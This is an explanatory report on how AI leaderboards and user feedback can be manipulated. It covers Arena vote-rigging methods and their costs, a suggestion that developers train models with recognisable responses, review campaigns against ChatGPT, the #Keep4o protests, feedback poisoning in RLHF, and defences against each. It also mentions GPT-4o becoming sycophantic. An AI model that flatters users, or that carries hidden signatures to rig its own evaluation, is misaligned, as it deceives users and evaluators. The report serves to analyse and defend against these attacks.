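The researchers therefore trained a detector for each combination of a prompt and a target model. They collected 50 answers to the prompt from the target and 50 from other models, counted how often each word appeared in each answer, and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on 80 percent of them. On ordinary English prompts, it classified 92 to 96 percent of the remaining answers correctly for the seven models they report in detail, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using only the length of an answer gave 67 to 78 percent accuracy. Prompts about maths or code and prompts in languages other than English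 worked better, and the best prompts gave accuracy above 95 percent for most models.

A developer can promote its own model even more easily. It can log every answer the model gives through its paid service and check whether an answer on Arena is in the log, or it can train the model to respond to certain prompts in a way only the developer would notice.

### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues estimated the size of an attack by adding rigged votes to a copy of 1.67 million real votes on 129 models. Their simulated attacker voted only after detecting the target model. They counted every prompt the attacker submitted as an interaction, whether or not a vote followed.

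| Move | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd (ChatGPT-4o) | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 4th (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th (GPT-4o) | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th (LLaMA-13B) | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its results include two exceptions near the top. Pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took 3,125 votes, and lifting GPT-4o mini from fourth to third took 1,236. GPT-4o was hard to push down or overtake because it already had over 77,000 votes, far more than its neighbours. Models near the bottom had only a few thousand votes each and were much easier to move.

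The number of interactions is the better measure of effort. One person submitting 200 prompts a day would need almost three years to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first, while 1,000 people working at the same rate could do it in about a day. Both approaches would stand out because the average user in the data had cast only 3.5 votes.

The vote counts probably leave out many of the votes the attacker would cast. Each model appears in about 1.6 percent of battles (2 out of 129), and 3,127 is about 1.5 percent of 206,000, so the figure seems to include only battles in which the target appeared. The researchers assumed that the detector raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Over 206,000 battles, the attacker would therefore cast at least 10,000 votes for other models mistaken for the target. Those votes would be spread over more than a hundred models and might mostly cancel out,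 but they would give the site much more suspicious behaviour to detect.

### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets round the number of accounts up to a whole number. The other terms are the price of one account, the price of one action and the one-time cost of training the detector.

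If a site has no defences, the attacker needs only one account and each action is almost free, so the main cost is building the detector. Collecting 50 answers from each of 30 models costs at most $2.20 per prompt, and the researchers used 200 prompts, so they estimated a cost of $440. This estimate excludes the cost of getting past the real site's defences, which already included bot detection, limits on how often people could vote, and a check for malicious users.

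Requiring a login raises the price of an account, because each one needs its own email address, phone number or social media profile. Rate limits lower m, the number of actions each account can take, so the attacker needs more accounts. The two work best together. If an account costs $1 and the site allows 20 actions on each, an attack with 206,000 interactions would need 10,300 accounts, and its cost would rise from $440 to about $10,700. Most honest visitors already have an email address and would lose nothing. But a login may put off people who prefer to stay anonymous, which could change whose preferences the ranking reflects.

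A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for computers, adds a cost to every action, but it is a weak defence by itself because commercial services solve CAPTCHAs in bulk. At an assumed 0.2 cents each, solving 206,000 would cost $412.

Ignoring votes on prompts someone has used before looks far more effective. If the attacker has to train a new $2.20 detector for every action, the same attack costs about $453,000. But this estimate holds only if each detector works for just one prompt, and other researchers have since built a classifier that also works on new prompts.

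### Testing the voters

A site can also check whether a user votes like other people. For each user, Huang and colleagues calculate

T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where each p is the probability that an ordinary user would have made that choice. A string of unusual choices gives a high T. The site then simulates many honest users and flags the real one if fewer than 1 percent of the simulated users have a T at least as high. With that cut-off, about 1 percent of honest users get flagged too, which would have been up to 4,800 of the 477,000 people in the data.

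The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their model didn't appear. It missed those who voted in these battles for whichever model ranked higher on the public leaderboard, because typical users vote that way.

One proposed defense is to publish slightly wrong ratings. Attackers who vote to match the published order then make choices that honest users wouldn't, and the site can spot them by comparing their votes with the real order. Larger errors expose more attackers but also make the public ranking less accurate, which seems a serious drawback for a site whose only product is an accurate ranking.

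Huang and colleagues concede that almost nothing would stop a rich attacker who hires many people to vote. A large group of unpaid fans would have the same advantage, since each of them already has an email address and can solve a CAPTCHA. They would still need a way to recognize the model. If they shared a list of prompts, they could be detected by the repetition.

### Votes on other models' battles

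An attacker who votes only when one particular model appears leaves about 98 percent of their battles unused. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use those battles too. Because Arena fits all the ratings together, a vote between any two models can also change a third model's rank.

An attacker can move a target model up a leaderboard by voting in matchups that don't include it. Suppose there are three models and each pair has met 1,000 times. A rival beat the target 520 to 480 and beat a third model 600 to 400, and the target beat the third model 580 to 420. The rival leads the target by 14 points. Adding 61 votes for the target over the rival would put the target ahead. Adding 108 votes for the third model over the rival would also put the target ahead, because the losses would lower the rival's rating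 below the target's. This indirect method takes more votes, but on a leaderboard with 129 models the attacker gets many more chances to use it.

The attacker in Min and colleagues' study first guesses which two models wrote the answers. A program then calculates how each possible choice (a win for either model, a tie or no vote) would change the ratings, and picks the one that most improves the target's position relative to the model directly above it. This calculation requires the full voting history. A second version needs only the published ratings and estimates the changes with the simpler rating formula used in chess.

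They tested both on about 1.7 million real votes. This table shows how many places a model that started 92nd gained when the attacker knew which models were in each battle:

| Battles | Voting only on the target | Voting on every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | up to 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | up to 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | up to 13 | 21–22 |

Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, even when the attacker abstains, so their vote counts correspond to Huang and colleagues' interactions. Min and colleagues conclude that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. That fits the table if it means gaining one place in the crowded middle of the ranking, where 5,000 battles gained five places. It doesn't mean that a few hundred votes could make a model number one.

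The attack also worked under less favorable conditions. With 20,000 battles, the target gained five or six places even if it appeared in none of them. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the battles, the gain was four to six places. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place.

The most realistic simulation was much smaller, with 25 models and about 23,000 earlier votes. The attacker had to use a trained classifier to recognize the models. The target model rose about five places on average if the attacker had the voting history, and about three if not. In a separate test on answers from the real site, the classifier identified the model correctly for 328 of 360 answers, though these came from only three models. It also worked on prompts it had not seen in training, which casts doubt on the $453,000 estimate above.

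### Filtering unlikely votes

Min and colleagues also tried several defences. Suspending users who abstain or declare a tie too many times in a row removed 80 percent of the gain from the simplest attack. Their version of the voter test caught the attacker who used the voting history. But when that attacker cast about 20 percent of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20 percent and the attack kept more than 85 percent of its effect.

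Another defence filters votes instead of accounts, so it also works against an attacker with many accounts. It discards a vote if the losing model's predicted chance of winning was above a threshold, such as 70 percent. This reduced the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. The filter also discards honest votes. If a model deserves to win 75 percent of its battles against another, a quarter of honest votes go to the weaker model, and the filter deletes all of those and none of the votes for the stronger one. Using it continuously would make strong models look stronger than they are.

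Surprising votes have an unusually large effect. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research from MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The researchers searched the whole dataset for the most influential votes after the fact, so the result doesn't estimate how many votes an attack would take. It does show that the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied. When the race is that close, an attacker may need very few votes to change which model comes first, but the order of the top two doesn't mean much even without manipulation.

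### Later attacks on paper

More recent studies have reduced the number of interactions these attacks need or extended the attacks to other leaderboards. *InterPol* (2026) combined votes for a target model with votes against the models above it. In its simulation, lifting OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first took 22,200 interactions, compared with 45,800 when the attacker voted only on battles that included o3. Even 45,800 is far below Huang and colleagues' 206,000, but the studies used different models and data, so the difference doesn't show how much easier the real site has become to attack.

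*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) found that image generators can be recognized from their pictures, so hiding their names also offers limited protection. It cites earlier work in which 10 percent bad votes could shift a model by up to five places.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) draws on voting theory. Bradley-Terry rankings share weaknesses with the Borda count, a voting system in which candidates earn points for their place on each ballot. The paper tests dishonest voting, strategic nomination (manipulating which models compete) and strategic prompting (manipulating which questions people ask). All three substantially changed models' rankings on LMArena data. The main results assume that the attacker can identify the models, and the researchers didn't test the attacks on the live leaderboard for ethical reasons.

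### Reported attacks and Arena's changes

No public evidence shows that anyone has rigged Arena's votes on a meaningful scale. In a note in Huang and colleagues' paper, the operators said they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. They might have missed a careful attacker, however, because one who voted like everyone else in most battles would have passed the tests described above.

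Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* doesn't report an attack between August 2025 and late October 2026 either, although its purpose is to list new models and changes in method. Several of those changes make rigging harder:

- In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It explained this as a way to get rid of arbitrary votes, not organized ones.
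- In January 2026, it started applying its filter for answers that reveal a model's identity more consistently, and removing duplicate votes on images and videos. The rankings barely changed.
- In March 2026, it limited votes on videos to the person who had written the prompt. Until then, other members of its Discord community had been able to see the videos and vote too, which would have made vote brigading fairly easy.
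- In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats. Arena turns 10 percent of its chats with a single model into a battle between two random ones.

The last change may help the most, though Arena introduced it to make the ratings more stable. Like Steam's prompt to review a game, it brings in votes from people who hadn't set out to vote. It also brought new biases. For example, a model did better if earlier answers in the chat came from the same company, and Arena now corrects for this in its calculations.

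It is less clear how far Arena has adopted the defences that make accounts harder to obtain. In 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot check. Arena now offers accounts, but it doesn't mention a login requirement for voting in its rules or FAQ, and in the FAQ it invites people to vote as often as they like.

LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. But the same data would give an attacker the voting history needed for Min and colleagues' stronger attack. Withholding the votes would probably not be worth the loss of trust, because the version of the attack that used only the published ratings did nearly as well in the large simulation.

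### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A developer can also get a misleadingly high ranking without dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, criticized the practice of testing several versions of a model privately on the leaderboard and publishing only the best result. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its finding that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. According to the paper, this undisclosed testing benefited a handful of companies.

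Choosing the best of many results exaggerates a model's quality because ratings are partly luck. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that this bias disappears quickly once a model is public and collects new votes. LMArena also planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from private testing as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes.

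New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not any part that comes from finding out what voters like. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well, and a company that can try 27 variants has more chances to discover such preferences than one that tries two. The winning variant would then keep its high rating because voters prefer it, whether or not it is more useful.

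In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o on LMArena, but the version tested there differed from the one Meta released to the public, according to *Arena (AI platform)*. Under the current rules, a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

Logins, rate limits and voter tests can't prevent any of this, because the voters are doing nothing wrong. Arena instead has to decide how many variants developers may test and which results they must disclose. Its position is then somewhat like Valve's, since it sells evaluations to the same kinds of companies it ranks.

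## Campaigns against AI products so far

Users have campaigned against AI products several times since 2023, mostly through app stores, social media and subscription cancellations. OpenAI made a concession after two of these campaigns. There is no public evidence that any of them changed a model's training, though one may have done so indirectly.

### Snapchat's chatbot

In April 2023, the messaging app Snapchat put a chatbot called My AI in its users' chat lists, and only paying subscribers could remove it. The Washington Times (2023) reported that users flooded app stores with one-star reviews. Daily reviews rose to at least five times the normal level. Snapchat's review score in Apple's US store fell from 3.05 to 1.67 within a week, according to the analytics firm Apptopia.

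That score is probably an average of recent reviews. Lowering a lifetime average that far would have taken about two one-star ratings for every existing rating, and Snapchat had been collecting ratings for over a decade.

Most of the anger was about where Snapchat chose to put its chatbot. OpenAI had trained the underlying model, and there was no obvious way for a one-star review of Snapchat to affect that training.

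### The one-star reviews of ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI systems for classified work at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its competitor Anthropic had failed to reach a deal. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic didn't believe the contracts it had seen would rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

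ChatGPT's ratings in Apple's US store then fell sharply. The most detailed figures come from Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, a post for the analytics company Sensor Tower. She mostly gives percentage changes from one day to the next, which say little without a starting number. But she also gives one absolute count, more than 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday 2 March, and the other days follow from it by division:

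| Day | Change in one-star reviews | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 February | n/a | about 50 |
| Saturday 28 February | +775% | about 430 |
| Sunday 1 March | +100% | about 860 |
| Monday 2 March | +480% | over 5,000 |

The implied numbers are rough, and they depend on all of Lee's figures covering the same kind of review in the same store. If they are about right, the 775 percent increase that made the news was fewer than 400 extra reviews. The much larger surge came two days later.

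Five-star reviews fell by half over the weekend and by another 42 percent on Monday. Some satisfied users may have stopped reviewing or changed their minds about the app.

Even 6,300 one-star reviews in three days would hardly change the average rating of a very popular app. If ChatGPT had a million ratings with a mean of 4.8, that many one-star reviews would lower the mean to about 4.78. People can also leave stars without writing a review, so there may have been more low ratings than reviews, but it would have taken far more low ratings for someone looking up the app to notice a difference.

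Users also deleted the app. US uninstalls rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday, and over the next few days they averaged three times the previous month's level. The effect on use was smaller. Daily US users fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but Lee puts the total only 2 percent below the previous week's, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull.

Many people went to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it became the most popular iPhone app in the US on Saturday and the most popular app across all phones on Monday. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing a user's history from another chatbot, and Similarweb, another analytics firm, cautioned that factors besides the defence debate may have contributed to the rise.

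### Organized or spontaneous

An online campaign called QuitGPT was asking people to leave ChatGPT. It claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. That total counts people who cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website, so we can't tell from it how many wrote a review. Even if QuitGPT supporters had written every one-star review in those three days, only about one in 240 supporters would have written one.

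About four fifths of the reviews came on Monday, three days after the deal. Calls to leave bad ratings could explain the delay, but so could press coverage, which was still spreading. Distinguishing the two causes would require the texts of the reviews and the dates of any posts asking for ratings. As with *Spore*, both probably contributed, and people who copied each other may have outnumbered those who followed a campaign.

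There seems to be no public report that Apple removed any of the reviews, and it might not have had grounds to. In *Inability of Apple to remedy review bombing*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of another app complains that Apple gave two different standards for removing a review. One required the review to be spam, an attack or hate speech, and the other required it to be offensive or factually inaccurate. A calm one-star review that objects to a military contract meets none of these conditions, even if thousands of people post one on the same day.

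It is also unclear how long the surge lasted. Lee's figures end on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising.

### The changes to the Pentagon contract

On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional contract language that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from commercial sellers. The original contract already prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day, citing sources, that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

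Axios linked the change to a widespread backlash over surveillance. The ratings were probably a minor part of that backlash. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's own employees had publicly questioned the deal and that users had cancelled their accounts and moved to a competitor. Employees who might resign and subscribers who stop paying matter more to OpenAI than a slightly lower average rating. The timing also suggests that the ratings had little influence, because most of the reviews came on the day of the announcement, when negotiations must already have been well advanced.

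OpenAI presented the new language as a clarification of principles it shared with the department, and didn't mention users' ratings or uninstalls. A company would probably write this whether or not it had given in to pressure. The deal stayed in place, so people who objected to any military work did not get what they wanted.

There is no sign that the reviews affected a model. They were posted in Apple's store and were not part of OpenAI's feedback data. Even if OpenAI had trained on them, they concerned a contract and not the model's answers, so there was no particular answer for the training to make less likely.

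### GPT-4o's return in August 2025

The #Keep4o campaign, which was about a model, began when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Consumers had no transition period. Once their account received GPT-5, they lost the older models, and existing conversations continued with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

Users protested on X and Reddit and circulated petitions. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Willison recorded him adding that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

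The evidence linking the protest to the concession is fairly strong in this case. Altman thanked users for their feedback on GPT-4o in the same message, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had restored the model after hearing from some of its paying users. The concession was also easy to make, since OpenAI had been running the model until the day before and, like the companies that backed down over games, only had to undo one recent decision.

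### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected every public English post on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. More than half of the accounts posted once, while the ten busiest wrote 28 percent of the posts. A rating site normally allows each account one vote per product, but a few determined people posting repeatedly under a hashtag can make a campaign look much larger than it is. The posts also targeted Altman, whose account received 39 percent of the replies.

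Two researchers read all the posts and marked each one for ten themes, which fell into two groups:

- Relational attachment appeared in about 27 percent of the posts. These users described GPT-4o as a friend or companion, sometimes with a name. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."
- Instrumental dependency appeared in about 13 percent. These users had built their work around the model, and some found GPT-5 less creative.

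About 6 percent of the posts expressed both, and nearly 60 percent matched none of the ten themes. The researchers' main measure of agreement averaged 0.93 out of 1, partly because most themes were rare and it's easy to agree that a rare theme is absent. Cohen's kappa, which is stricter in such cases, averaged about 0.51.

Lai then tested whether the loss of choice had turned private grievances into a protest about rights, using a program to search the posts for phrases about losing a choice and for words about rights, consent or democracy. Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and in 14.9 percent of the others. Mentions of losing a choice had no clear link to the language of grief or betrayal.

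This finding is weaker than it looks. Rights language was common (52 percent) only among the 31 posts with the most forceful phrases, such as "forced". The program also found only about a tenth of the posts that the human readers had marked as about a loss of choice. Lai describes the two word lists as separate, but the published examples include "removed without consent" on one and "consent" on the other, so a single phrase may have put some posts in both groups.

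Lai's explanation of why people protested instead of leaving is more convincing. It draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Someone who thinks of a companion as inseparable from GPT-4o can't take it to another company, so they can only complain. The people who gave ChatGPT one star in March 2026, however, could switch to Claude, which was free to download and did much the same job.

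A similar dispute took place in 2023, when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Lai summarizes research which found that users felt betrayed and experienced the change as the death of their companion. The summary doesn't mention app ratings, so it isn't evidence of a rating campaign.

### GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026

The conflict continued after GPT-4o came back. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified the removal by saying that newer models now had the qualities users had asked for and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

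Protest resumed on a larger scale. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Daily posts peaked around the retirement, above the August level. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), users organized in the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTcomplaints and planned demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities.

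Their demands had also grown. In a press release on 10 February, #keep4o (2026) called on OpenAI to restore the model, publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and apologize in a signed statement. It threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on 13 February and asked American regulators to investigate. In March, the campaign published a guide to consumer complaints in the European Union, with email templates in three languages.

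OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers can still use GPT-4o through the company's API. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API, leaving a version from November 2024 as the most recent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements.

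#keep4o disputed the 0.1 percent figure, objecting that OpenAI had counted about 800 million users, most of whom didn't pay and therefore couldn't select GPT-4o. That is a fair objection to the percentage, because if one user in 20 paid, the same people would make up 2 percent of those who had the choice. The campaign also argued that OpenAI had driven people away from the model by rerouting their conversations and leaving bugs unfixed. Outsiders can't check either side's account, because only OpenAI has the usage data.

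But 0.1 percent of 800 million is 800,000 people, more than a hundred times the number of accounts in Wu's collection. Many people who still used GPT-4o every day evidently never posted under the hashtag.

### Why the same demand failed the second time

Both protests asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, which it could do, and the second protest was larger. The outcome must therefore have depended on something besides the size of the protest and whether OpenAI could meet the demand.

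The amount of notice is one likely factor. In August, people lost the model overnight and OpenAI looked careless. In February they had two weeks' notice, which made the decision look deliberate, although #keep4o supporters considered it a breach of Altman's promise of plenty of notice. OpenAI could also point to alternatives, saying that users' feedback had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and that people could now adjust a chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

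OpenAI may also have been less willing to keep GPT-4o than another model. GPT-4o had become sycophantic in April 2025, and OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Protesters who called GPT-4o irreplaceable may have strengthened OpenAI's belief that some users were too attached to it.

The condition Altman had set in August was about usage, and a post on X doesn't change how many customers use a model each day. The most effective way to support GPT-4o may have been to get more subscribers to select it regularly. It is unknown whether that would have saved the model, since OpenAI never said how many users would be enough.

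The campaign still got part of what it wanted, at least for a while. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, one of the models that users' feedback had shaped, in November 2025. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after it removed GPT-4o.

### No sign of coordinated thumbs-downs

There is no public evidence that #Keep4o participants coordinated thumbs-down votes inside ChatGPT. Lai doesn't report any such effort. Wu used a language model to sort the posts into eight themes and ten kinds of demand, and ratings aren't among them. The collective action theme covers petitions, community activities and attempts to attract attention. These categories are approximate because Wu has so far checked only part of the model's work. The larger categories could include a few calls for thumbs-downs, and the study didn't cover private chat groups.

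Participants had good reason to concentrate on other methods. They wanted attention from Altman and the press, which private thumbs-downs wouldn't have brought. A thumbs-down on a GPT-5 answer might have slightly changed a later model's answers, but it couldn't have brought back GPT-4o. Users who were simply disappointed with GPT-5 probably gave it some thumbs-downs anyway, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell those apart from an organized effort.

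The campaign may have affected training indirectly. If OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer because users had complained, it may have changed the training data or the instructions for human raters, though a different system prompt or new settings could have achieved much of the effect. OpenAI didn't specify how the feedback shaped the models. In either case, its staff would have read the complaints and decided how to respond, whereas feedback poisoning works only if nobody makes that decision.

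### False praise for a London steakhouse

In October 2024, Londoners on Reddit began recommending Angus Steakhouse, a chain with branches in the city's tourist areas, as an outstanding place to eat. Most of them didn't mean it. They wanted to keep tourists and influencers away from the restaurants they liked, and hoped the recommendations would show up in search engines and AI search tools.

This campaign used posts rather than ratings, and it could work without affecting a model's training. An AI search tool looks up web pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer partly on what it finds. A popular thread can therefore influence answers within days, and its influence can end as soon as the tool stops retrieving the thread. False praise for one restaurant also faces little competition, as does a poisoned rating about an obscure subject.

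There is no good evidence of how many tourists the posts misled. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, so the praise may also have ended up in training data, but nobody appears to have shown that a model recommends the chain because of it.

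## Which defences carry over to AI feedback, and what the precedents predict

Review platforms limit campaigns by controlling who can rate, when ratings count and how much weight each one gets. A chatbot company could apply the same methods to thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but platforms developed most of these methods to protect a public score, not a trained model.

### Proof of use and waiting periods

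People can press the thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer only after they have received one, whereas anyone can rate a game on Metacritic without playing it. This built-in proof of use requires nothing extra from honest users, but the barrier is low because an account is often free and one question is enough.

A company could require more from users before it counts their ratings. X, for example, requires a phone number from a trusted carrier before people can rate Community Notes, the corrections that users add to misleading posts. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimate that maintaining such an account costs about $3 a month. At that price, 5,000 sock puppets would cost one person around $15,000 a month, but 5,000 real users with their own phones would pay nothing extra. A phone requirement would also exclude some honest people. As on Steam, proof of use does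 little against a protest by customers, and nearly everyone who rates a chatbot's answers is a customer.

Waiting periods carry over better. Users of a chatbot have no score to wait for, so they lose nothing if the company holds their ratings for two weeks. The delay lets staff look for the news story or forum post behind a surge before the ratings reach a model.

The drawback of waiting is that the data gets older. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model for Meta's AI characters on human judgements from a batch dated 25 days after its last training batch. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 57 percent on recorded conversations and from 61 to 50 percent on live ones, where it did no better than chance. A two-week wait would probably reduce accuracy less, and part of the drop may come from changes in the product. Waiting also doesn't help against a slow campaign that never causes a surge.

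### Exclusion windows

Before training, a company can use an exclusion window more precisely than Steam does, by leaving out only the ratings on one subject and keeping everything else from the same week.

The window no longer works after training, because deleting ratings from the log doesn't undo their effect on the model. The company has to return to a version it saved before the campaign and repeat the later training without those ratings. If it releases a model every month and discovers in June that a campaign took place in March, it may have to rebuild three versions. Meta's character models also learn from answers that earlier models wrote, so an affected version can pass on what it learned even if nobody uses the original ratings again.

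Record-keeping is therefore part of the defence, because a company can't tell how far to roll back a model unless it knows which ratings went into each version. It also needs to be fairly sure that a surge in ratings was a campaign, because a wave of thumbs-downs after a bad update may be some of its most useful feedback.

### Account weighting and disclosure

IMDb gives some votes more weight than others, and statisticians have a standard way to do something similar with AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes models in which each rater has a separate reliability parameter. A common form is

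P(rater k prefers answer A to B) = σ(βₖ(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers and σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If βₖ is close to zero, rater k's choices look like coin tosses, and the model learns almost nothing from them. If βₖ is large, they count for a lot.

Weighting raters by their estimated reliability, βₖ, works against people who click at random. It works less well against a campaign of long-standing users, because their earlier honest ratings have given them a high βₖ. It can also treat a sincere minority as unreliable because its members disagree with everyone else. In the PRISM dataset, which the review mentions, the differences between users are what researchers want to study. Weighting also requires a history for each rater, so it conflicts with privacy rules like Anthropic's, which separate feedback from the user's ID.

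Disclosure is harder to transfer. Steam can put a notice next to a game's score, but thumbs-downs on AI responses don't feed into a public score. A company could still publish how many ratings it excluded, on what subject and why, which would meet part of Wirzburger's demand that platforms explain how they restrict users' speech. But this could teach campaigners what gets noticed. It could also encourage protesters to use thumbs-downs by giving them a public number, which they now lack.

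X accepts the first risk by publishing the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker could process the text of every note for at most $20, and they see no way to raise that cost without giving up transparency. They used the same public data to find a weakness in the system.

### The share of a topic

Suppose 5,000 people agree to each give one thumbs-down to a chatbot's answers about a local hospital. If the chatbot has 100 million users, the campaigners are 0.005 percent of them. But if those answers get 2,000 other ratings during the campaign, the campaigners supply 5,000 of the 7,000 ratings, or 71 percent.

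| Other ratings on the topic | Campaign's share of the topic |
|---|---|
| 200 | 96% |
| 2,000 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 20% |
| 200,000 | 2.4% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.25% |

The campaign would barely show in the company's overall figures. If the company normally receives 10 million ratings in the period and 20 percent of them are thumbs-downs, the campaign raises that share to 20.04 percent. Among ratings about the hospital, the share rises from 20 to 77 percent. Monitoring by topic therefore matters much more than monitoring the campaign's share of all feedback. A limit like Meta's, which caps each character at 3 percent of the sampled conversations, wouldn't help, since all the ratings about the hospital make up only 0.07 percent of the total.

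Guo and colleagues' method suits this kind of monitoring because it can compare each type of query with its own history, as it does for products. A shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove coordination. The method still can't identify the 5,000 accounts if each took part only once.

The most exposed topics are the hardest to monitor. Guo and colleagues advise against scoring anything with too little history, and a subject with 20 ratings a month has hardly any. The company could get a more reliable baseline by grouping the hospital with every other hospital in the country, but the combined topic might draw 200,000 ratings, and the campaign would make up only 2.4 percent of them. Checking several levels of detail at once is probably worthwhile, even if it means accepting more false alarms.

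The campaign's influence on the answers may differ from its 71 percent share of the feedback, because the reward model also learns from ratings of other hospitals and the company may sample only a fraction of the ratings. No published experiment measures how an answer changes as a campaign's share of the feedback on a topic grows.

### Limiting each rater's influence

The simplest cap counts at most one rating per person and topic in each training round. It stops one person with one account from rating the hospital repeatedly, but it doesn't limit 5,000 people who each rate it once.

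A cap on the number of ratings also doesn't prevent exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a method based on the median for that problem:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values each feature of an answer, and how uncertain the estimate is.
2. For each feature, take the median across raters, allowing for the uncertainty.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of the medians that remain plausible.

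When ratings are combined by taking the mean, a rater who cares slightly about brevity can gain by pretending to care enormously. Exaggerating gains little if the median is used instead, because raising a rating that is already above the median doesn't change the median.

The paper proves that any method that completely prevents raters from gaining by lying will, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The median method avoids this limit by making further assumptions and allowing raters a small incentive to lie.

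It would also be hard to use with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first step requires many varied comparisons from each person, but users of Meta's chatbot reacted with a heart to about one message in a thousand. And if campaigners make up 71 percent of the raters on a topic, the median rater is a campaigner.

Another approach limits how likely a group is to change the result. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a training method that uses users' preferences in successive rounds. If an attacker controls m of the s preferences in each of b rounds, the chance that the final model changes is at most

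(2m + 1)b/√(2πs).

With a million preferences in each of ten rounds, ten dishonest ones per round have at most an 8 percent chance of changing the model. The limit rises to 80 percent for a hundred dishonest preferences per round, and the formula gives no guarantee for 5,000. A hundred times as many honest users would protect against only about ten times as many attackers. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, but it offers strong protection only against small groups.

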